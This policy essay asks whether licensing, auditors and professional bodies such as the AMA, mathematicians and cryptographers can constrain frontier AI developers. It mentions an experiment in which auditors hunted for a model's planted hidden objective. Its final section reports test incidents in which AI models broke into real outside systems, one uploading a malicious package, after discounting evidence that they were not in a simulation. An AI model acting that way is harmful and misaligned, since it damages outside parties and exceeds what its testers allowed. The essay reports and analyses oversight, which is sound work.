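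Sharma's exemption for research leaves a gap in the oversight of models that a company keeps to itself. Sharma compares AI researchers to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory and are not practising medicine. But an unreleased model could break out of its test environment, or a thief could copy it. Even in medicine, an ethics committee normally has to approve experiments on people. Sharma accepts that AI research may need another kind of regulation. Much of the oversight of frontier models would have to come from that regulation, because training comes before any sale.

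AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers and does a growing share of their research, but it holds no licence that a professional body could revoke. It also reduces the number of people a company has to persuade. If AI cuts the number of engineers needed for a task from 20 to two, the company has to find only two who will go along with an improper order.

The licensing board could treat the AI's work as the work of the engineer who supervises it, as state bars do with lawyers. The engineer, like the lawyer, would then have more to review than anyone can read. The single-signature scheme would survive automation better than Sharma's, because it needs a responsible person at a few important points rather than at every step. But engineers as a group would lose much of the bargaining power that Sharma hopes a licence would give them.

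### What should an AI auditor know?

Outside auditors don't depend on the developer for a salary, though they may depend on it for fees. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines whether AI auditing could become a profession. It covers "assurance", a broader term for measuring and reporting whether an AI system deserves trust. Assurance includes audits, red-teaming and assessments of a system's likely effects on people.

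The researchers interviewed 15 people who had worked on audits, model evaluations, technical standards or training for auditors. They asked what assurance is for, what an outside profession could contribute and what it would need to work well. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors should check companies' claims about performance and risk. They also agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, a good grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it.

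Some interviewees wanted standards because they would make clear what an audit must cover, while others had found that standards narrowed the audit and limited what it could achieve. Certifying auditors had support, but interviewees disagreed on who should do it, and some doubted that certificates would make audits much more effective. The interviewees expected the profession to develop mainly through regulation and commercial demand.

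Fifteen interviews can reveal disagreements but are too few to show how common each view is. People who sell audits or training stand to gain from a recognised profession, so their doubts about certification are more persuasive than their support for it. Interviews also cannot show whether certified auditors find more faults than uncertified ones.

Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, since an auditor of bank software needs different knowledge from an auditor of social media. Separate tracks are sensible, and frontier models would probably need their own. Groves and colleagues also want standards and training to show how assurance serves clients' business needs as well as accountability, because companies may not buy audits unless regulators press them to. This approach is realistic about the market but risky, since an auditor trained to serve a client's business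 may find it harder to deliver a damaging report.

Existing credentials mostly cover law and management. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has offered an Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate since 2024. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on AI law, risk frameworks and how an organisation should govern the AI it develops or uses, but they don't have to test a model. ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, added an AI certificate in 2025 for those who already hold an auditing qualification. These certificates may help a hospital or a bank choose a compliance manager. But anyone may audit AI without one, so losing one would not end an auditor's career.

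A practical exam would better show whether someone can audit a frontier model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. A certifying body could run tests like this regularly, with a different planted fault each time. The result also suggests that even skilled auditors may miss a serious fault if the developer gives them only the access an ordinary customer has.

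### How American accountants lost control of auditing

Financial auditors have had licences, a professional code and malpractice lawsuits for decades. American companies that sell shares to the public have needed independent audits since the 1930s, and state boards license the accountants. But until 2002 the profession largely supervised itself. The accountants' national institute wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. The Public Oversight Board oversaw these reviews, but the profession funded it and it could not punish anyone. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted special reviews of whether firms were staying independent of their clients, and the profession refused to pay for them.

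The arrangement collapsed with the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions, objected to how Enron was recording some of its deals. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen stopped Bass from advising on its accounts. Enron went bankrupt that December. Weeks later, another big firm, Deloitte, completed its review of Andersen's quality controls and passed them.

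Bass is an awkward example for Sharma's argument. He had a licence, a professional code and a senior position, and he objected, but Andersen did not need him to change his mind because other licensed accountants were willing to accept what Enron wanted. His licence might have helped him more if an outside inspector could have read his objections while Enron was still in business.

Arthur Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed. The collapse hurt thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron, and it left companies with only four large auditors. A regulator might hesitate to impose the same penalty on one of the few groups able to test frontier models.

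In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and most of its money comes from a mandatory fee on public companies. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. The law that created the board banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the hiring of auditors from executives to a committee of independent directors.

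Sharma is partly right that accounting learned from its crises to protect the public, but the most important changes after Enron came from Congress, which took standards and inspections for public-company audits away from the profession. State boards kept the power to license accountants. The lesson for AI is that licensing needs an outside body that can inspect licence holders' work before a disaster.

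Inspection has not made audits reliable. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before, the board's inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts may still have been correct. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Some auditors have also cheated. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million after staff used leaked information about which audits the board would inspect. In 2022 EY paid $100 million because employees had cheated on exams, including the ethics exam for accountants.

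The board is also politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. The board's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's new leadership, which then cut the board's budget for 2026. An AI equivalent would face the same danger, probably from richer opponents.

### The auditors due by 31 December

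On 3 December 2026, officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House statement that followed. Each company promised to set up its own safety team and "hire an external auditor" by 31 December. By the same date, each must announce how it will introduce controls, including ones that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

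The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of each company's board should also aim to meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

The dates are in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. The delay could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards stricter. But an auditor who helped write a standard is poorly placed to judge whether it is good enough.

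"External" does not mean fully independent either. Groves and colleagues reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers with no contract with the company they examine, such as auditors whom a government appoints. Reviewers whom the company hires are "second-party", so the six companies have promised second-party audits. Financial auditors also have contracts with the companies they audit, which is one reason Congress surrounded them with other controls:

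| | Financial audit of an American public company | AI audit under the December 2026 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, by law | No |
| Who sets the standard? | The oversight board, with the SEC's approval | The companies, for their own internal controls |
| Who may do the audit? | A registered firm with licensed accountants | Anyone the company chooses |
| Who inspects the auditor? | The oversight board | Nobody yet |
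| What can a careless auditor lose? | Money, registration or a licence | The contract |

No existing group has all the skills these audits need. The large accounting firms know how to document evidence and deal with conflicts of interest, but testing a frontier model takes different skills. Specialist evaluation groups can test models but often need the developer's goodwill to get access. People with certificates like the IAPP's may know the law without being able to run a test. A qualified team would have to combine auditing, technical and legal skills, so it would make more sense to accredit teams than individuals. Accreditation should require teams to find faults that someone else has planted.

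Discipline is a bigger gap. The IAPP could withdraw a certificate, and a state accountancy board could act against a licensed accountant, but neither could stop an incompetent firm from auditing AI. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has relevant expertise and could in principle inspect the auditors. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to answer informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence. An auditor whose findings embarrassed a company close to the administration would need a supervisor that the White House could not easily pressure.

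A body with powers like the accounting board's would need an act of Congress. The task force should understand the model, since its chair, Jay Clayton, used to run the SEC. Until Congress acts, AI companies could write some of the rules for financial audits into their own contracts. The independent committee of directors could hire the auditor, and the company could agree to publish the auditor's name and conclusions. Public companies must announce a financial auditor's resignation or dismissal within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements that preceded it. If AI companies accepted the same rule, they would find it harder to quietly replace a critical auditor the way Andersen replaced Bass.

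## Whether professional bodies can constrain frontier developers

Frontier developers sell AI to doctors and lawyers, who answer to professional bodies. Those bodies might therefore be able to influence how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google build their models, even though no licence covers the engineers who train them. The argument needs four premises:

1. A professional body can bind its members, so that they act together on AI.
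2. Those members matter enough to a developer for it to change its conduct.
3. The change reaches how the developer trains, tests and releases its models.
4. The body knows what to demand.

A single body has to meet all four conditions. A medical board that controls every doctor in a state achieves little if losing those doctors would barely affect a developer. Knowing exactly which test to demand doesn't help experts if the developer can ignore them.

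### Acting together against a developer

State boards can punish a doctor or lawyer who relies on bad AI output. But to put pressure on a developer, members of a profession would have to refuse its products together or accept them only on agreed terms.

The American Medical Association (AMA) once organised this kind of refusal against a rival occupation, chiropractic. In the 1960s it labelled chiropractic an unscientific cult, and its ethics code barred doctors from associating professionally with unscientific practitioners. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, a federal judge ruled in 1987 that this was an illegal boycott, and an appeals court agreed in 1990. The AMA argued that it was protecting patients, but it could not show that a milder measure, such as a public information campaign, would have failed.

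A sympathetic cause doesn't necessarily protect a boycott from antitrust law either. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The fees were very low, and poor defendants might have gained from better-paid lawyers. A medical association that told its members to stop buying Claude until Anthropic delayed a risky model would have a less selfish motive than those lawyers, but it would still be organising a boycott.

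A safer option is for a board to rule that doctors may not rely on a tool whose developer withholds its error rates. Doctors could still buy any product that meets this condition. But a board run by practising doctors would need a state official to supervise the rule, and that official might say no, as Utah's did over AI prescribing.

### What doctors and lawyers spend

Suppose a professional body could organise a lawful refusal. How much money would a developer lose?

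The American Bar Association counts about 1.3 million lawyers in the United States, and roughly one million doctors are in active practice. If each of these 2.3 million people paid $100 a month for AI, they would spend $2.76 billion a year. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), Fortune reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Even if all the doctors and lawyers bought only from Anthropic, they would account for about 4% of its revenue.

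The price is an assumption, somewhere between an ordinary $20 subscription and specialist legal software. The result depends heavily on it, and on how many people take part:

| Assumption | Revenue at stake per year | Share of Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.3 million pay Anthropic $100 a month | $2.76 billion | 4.1% |
| They split the same spending evenly among three developers | $0.92 billion each | 1.4% |
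| One in ten of Anthropic's 2.3 million customers cancels | $0.28 billion | 0.4% |
| All 2.3 million pay Anthropic $500 a month | $13.8 billion | 20% |

Only the last of these would be a serious threat. Anthropic's revenue also grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, according to Fortune, and growth at that rate would replace the $2.76 billion in about ten days. A developer that was growing slowly, or had just lost another large customer, would have more reason to negotiate.

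These figures leave out what hospitals and law firms themselves spend, which could be much more than individuals spend on subscriptions. But executives make those purchases, and medical boards do not license executives. An accreditor such as the Joint Commission, which deals with the hospital itself, has a better chance of influencing what the hospital buys.

Some professionals get AI products free. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced in November 2026 that up to 200,000 researchers would get ChatGPT at no charge, which is worth up to $48 million a year at $20 a month each. OpenAI evidently wants scientists to use its product, perhaps for their feedback or the prestige, but they can't pressure it by threatening to cancel a paid subscription. American teachers are in the same position with Claude for Teachers, although they outnumber doctors and lawyers combined.

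Doctors could have more influence through their patients. If the AMA warned the public that a particular chatbot gave dangerous advice, the developer could lose customers outside the medical profession. Nobody has measured how many people would listen. More than half the country is already worried about AI, and many people use it anyway, so a warning might not change much.

### The AMA's plan to move liability

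The AMA may have more influence over developers by lobbying for laws than by using doctors' buying power, because a law binds a developer whether or not doctors are important customers. In autumn 2026 the association set out its view on who should pay when AI harms a patient.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a plan that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In the association's view, much of how AI reaches patients is outside their doctors' control. Its plan also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms under which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

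In November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital or insurer that required doctors to use a product would share responsibility for the harm.

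In an Alabama case, a patient died after being screened with software that looked for heart abnormalities, and the family sued. According to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Other developers could include the same term in their agreements.

The AMA's proposals could give developers a financial reason to reduce injuries. Suppose an AI system causes one serious injury per 100,000 consultations, and each injury costs $500,000 in compensation. Compensation would then cost $5 per consultation, or $50 million a year for a system that handles ten million. A test programme that halves the injuries would save the developer $25 million a year if the developer pays the compensation, but nothing if a contract moves that cost to doctors. Compulsory insurance would make the incentive harder to escape, because an insurer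 could charge more for a product with poor evidence, and a small vendor could not avoid paying by going bankrupt.

The plan also serves doctors' interests. Shielding them from liability would give them less reason to check the software's output, and it is hard to reconcile with the state boards' policy of holding doctors responsible. The case for protection is strongest when a hospital requires doctors to use a tool and the doctor cannot see that it relied on incomplete laboratory results, which is one of the AMA's examples. The case is much weaker when the doctor chose the tool and could have checked the results on the next screen.

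The cost would often fall first on the smaller company that built the medical product, rather than on the frontier developer. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that many generative AI devices run on general-purpose models from other companies, which vary in how much they disclose. A small vendor could ask the model's developer to share the liability, but it would have little bargaining power. If the cost did reach the developer, it would create an incentive to prevent injuries to patients, but no direct incentive to test whether the same model can help somebody attack a power grid.

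So far the AMA has only asked for these laws. If legislatures pass them, the laws could affect more developers than *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which concerns only one.

### A federal rule that could reach the model

The AMA's other proposal concerns the FDA, which in August 2026 published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The AMA called for oversight that increases with risk while leaving room for innovation. The FDA also received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

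The FDA (2026) asked for comments by 19 October on the general-purpose models behind these devices and on AI agents, as well as on the devices. One possibility is to require less evidence before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asked how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals, doctors, standards bodies and professional societies. The radiologists' registry already does some of this monitoring, so the FDA would not have to create a role for the profession.

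Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) raises the possibility that monitoring will need to cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's version of it. Such a medical rule would also affect frontier developers, because device makers would need to know when a developer changed its model and would probably want test results for each new version. A developer that refused could lose every customer that makes medical devices, which is a larger threat than losing individual subscribers.

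But the developer could comply without changing its other products. It might keep an older version running for medical customers and tell them months before switching it off. Patients would benefit because a device would no longer change without warning, but the developer could train and release its newest model as before.

The FDA may not choose this approach. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring that is too burdensome for the risk involved. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring. The agency can also regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, so the rule might not cover a general chatbot that answers health questions.

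### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematicians are not licensed, and no board disciplines them. But they have standing that AI companies want, because solving a famous problem is good evidence of what a model can do.

The mathematicians' first joint statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's worldwide body. Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, complained in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that companies' publicity was distorting the purpose of mathematics, which is mainly to expand human understanding.

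The second statement followed OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that an unreleased model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. The day before, the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and an Anthropic researcher had published progress on related questions. *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an article in 中国新闻周刊 (*China Newsweek*), reports that Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool on unpublished drafts and suspected that its models had learned from them. OpenAI denied this but conceded that it could not completely rule out an indirect effect of user data on training.

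Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) explains that the declaration grew out of a week's discussion and that the group did not consult more widely because the matter was urgent. The signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems, but they objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark and to the "mass production" of proofs, because mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas it teaches them. Stanislav Smirnov, one of the 25, told 中国新闻周刊 that AI is like an excavator, which digs faster than a team of archaeologists but may destroy what they came to find.

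More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, published an essay on why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and that a group of them could interpret an AI's proof as they would a very long human one. Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism, but his point about long proofs is fair, since no single person has absorbed every step in the classification of finite simple groups.

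OpenAI did change its behaviour somewhat. In October it announced three more results, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory, and wrote that "our release process continues to evolve in response to feedback" from academics (OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). It described the manuscripts as raw research data and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organised groups to make sense of the results and advised on how to release them.

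This is the clearest response by a frontier developer to a discipline's criticism, although the declaration was only one source of that criticism. OpenAI selected the shepherds and decided whether to follow their advice. The shepherds advised on the release of finished proofs and had no say over which model OpenAI trained or which problem it tried next. The medallists had complained about the race to solve famous problems, but OpenAI responded by improving how the solutions were published.

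Mathematicians also have less to withhold than they used to. OpenAI put its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how waves focus, into the proof-checking language Lean the day after a model found it. A developer that can check its proofs by computer doesn't need a referee to confirm that they are correct. It still needs people to explain why the proofs matter, and some of those people will criticize it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) accepted OpenAI's proof in quantum field theory but objected that the company had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

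Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that mathematicians have also started the Association for Human Mathematics. It could keep up the pressure after interest in one declaration fades. Like the Union, it can't give mathematicians orders, so it will have to persuade them.

### Expert review by consent

Cryptographers had a more urgent job in November 2026, after an internal Claude model found new results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) describes the four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, one of which contains a new attack.

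The main result was a quantum algorithm that could solve certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. A rough example shows why this alarmed people and why it needed expert interpretation. For a problem of size *n* = 1,000, an exponential method might take 2^1,000 steps, or about 10^301, while a quasi-polynomial one might take *n*^(log₂ *n*), or about 10^30. The improvement is enormous, but 10^30 steps is still a lot, and the computation actually needed depends on details that only a specialist could assess.

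The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack it examined does not break the main American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December the American standards agency said it remained confident in its standards.

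Of the groups in this section, the cryptographers had the best idea of what to look for. They also had good evidence, because a reviewer can mostly check a mathematical result from its proof, without seeing the model's training data. But the panel could assess the results only because Anthropic disclosed them. No professional rule required this, and another company might have kept such an attack secret. The panel's advice was also for people who use encryption, and didn't cover whether Anthropic should have trained a model that could find such attacks or how well the company should secure the model.

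Specialists who do examine models also depend on the developer's consent. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, much as a profession's code might. The assessors have the right skills and oversee the model itself, but OpenAI calls the arrangement a pilot, and they have no licence or statute to rely on if it decides not to continue.

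### Staff acting without a professional body

A frontier developer would find its own researchers the hardest people to replace. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories understood their request, which concerned training itself. But they addressed the government rather than their employers, and they did not threaten to stop work.

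The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

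In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued for more resignations. A resignation deprives a company of someone's skill and may give the public new information. But if only the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will raise fewer objections, and someone less critical may write the next safety report. People who leave also can no longer see what the company does next. Resignations are most likely to work if many people who are hard to replace leave at once, and least likely if they leave one at a time over several months.

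OpenAI's employees showed how much a united staff can do. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Within days Altman had returned and most of the board had gone. No professional body has changed a frontier developer's conduct so quickly. But a staff revolt doesn't always help oversight. The employees defeated the board, whose job was to oversee the company, and many of them had shares whose value depended on the outcome.

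Google's employees won a concession closer to what a profession might demand. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. A professional body with power over Google might have made it keep the promise, or at least explain the change. The 2018 signatories had no organisation that could do either.

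The 2026 letter may have had some effect on the companies' leaders. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among those who backed the call. But the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the resignations and public alarm of the same months. A chief executive can also support a slowdown in public while waiting for competitors to slow down first.

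### Can one sector's demand reach every user?

The best reply to these doubts is that a professional body can change a product for everyone by making demands only for its own sector. If doctors insist on a model that flags uncertain answers, the developer may find it easier to build that into the product it sells to everybody. Similarly, when California set stricter pollution limits than other states, car makers sometimes found it cheaper to sell cars built to California's limits nationwide.

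Whether one profession's demand changes an AI model for all customers depends on how the developer can meet it. A separate contract or a different setting costs very little, so the developer has no reason to extend either to other customers. The teachers' standard, for example, does not affect general-purpose products. Training a second frontier model for one profession would be extremely expensive, so demands that require different training are the most likely to spread to other customers. Developers will also resist these demands the most.

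In at least one documented case, professional knowledge changed a general product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. The experts helped define good answers and graded the model's responses. OpenAI then updated ChatGPT's default model for everyone and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the standard. It also added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its pre-release tests for future models.

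This change reached both training and testing, so the reply rests on more than theory. But the experts worked at OpenAI's invitation, and no professional body ordered the company to listen to them. Earlier in 2025, the American Psychological Association had pressed federal regulators about chatbots that pose as therapists, and in August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The lawsuit and its publicity probably did more to make the company act than any association did. Clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the responses they graded, which suggests that even the right profession may not have a single answer.

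According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance*, Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt took a similar view of professional norms, by which they mean the standards that people in an occupation expect of one another. They argue that such norms can play only a "limited role" in governing AI and are not enough by themselves. They are more hopeful about norms that develop from the bottom up, as a "reservoir" that other ways of holding AI to account could draw on. The mental health work fits this description well, since clinicians supplied the standard while courts and public opinion supplied much of the pressure. The AMA's liability plan would work the same way if a legislature adopted it.

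### Risks that belong to no sector

Some of the most serious risks don't arise in any profession's work, so a demand may have no sector to spread from. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

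CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a break-in similar to Anthropic's. Google later confirmed that its own models had also entered real companies' systems.

No doctor, lawyer or teacher was using these models, and nobody had asked the models to do work reserved for licensed professionals, so a medical board would have had no licence holder to question. The AMA's liability laws would not have applied without an injured patient, and the FDA's proposed monitoring covers only models inside medical devices. These measures also wouldn't cover a thief who copies an unreleased model, or AI that speeds up research on its own successor inside a company. Doctors might treat people hurt in an attack that began with one of these failures, but that gives them no special knowledge of how to prevent it.

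Security engineers would have known to require a check, by someone outside the test team, that the test environment had no route to the internet, and an automatic shut-off in case a model found one. A computing society could write those requirements into a standard within months, but Anthropic, Meta and Google would be free to ignore it.
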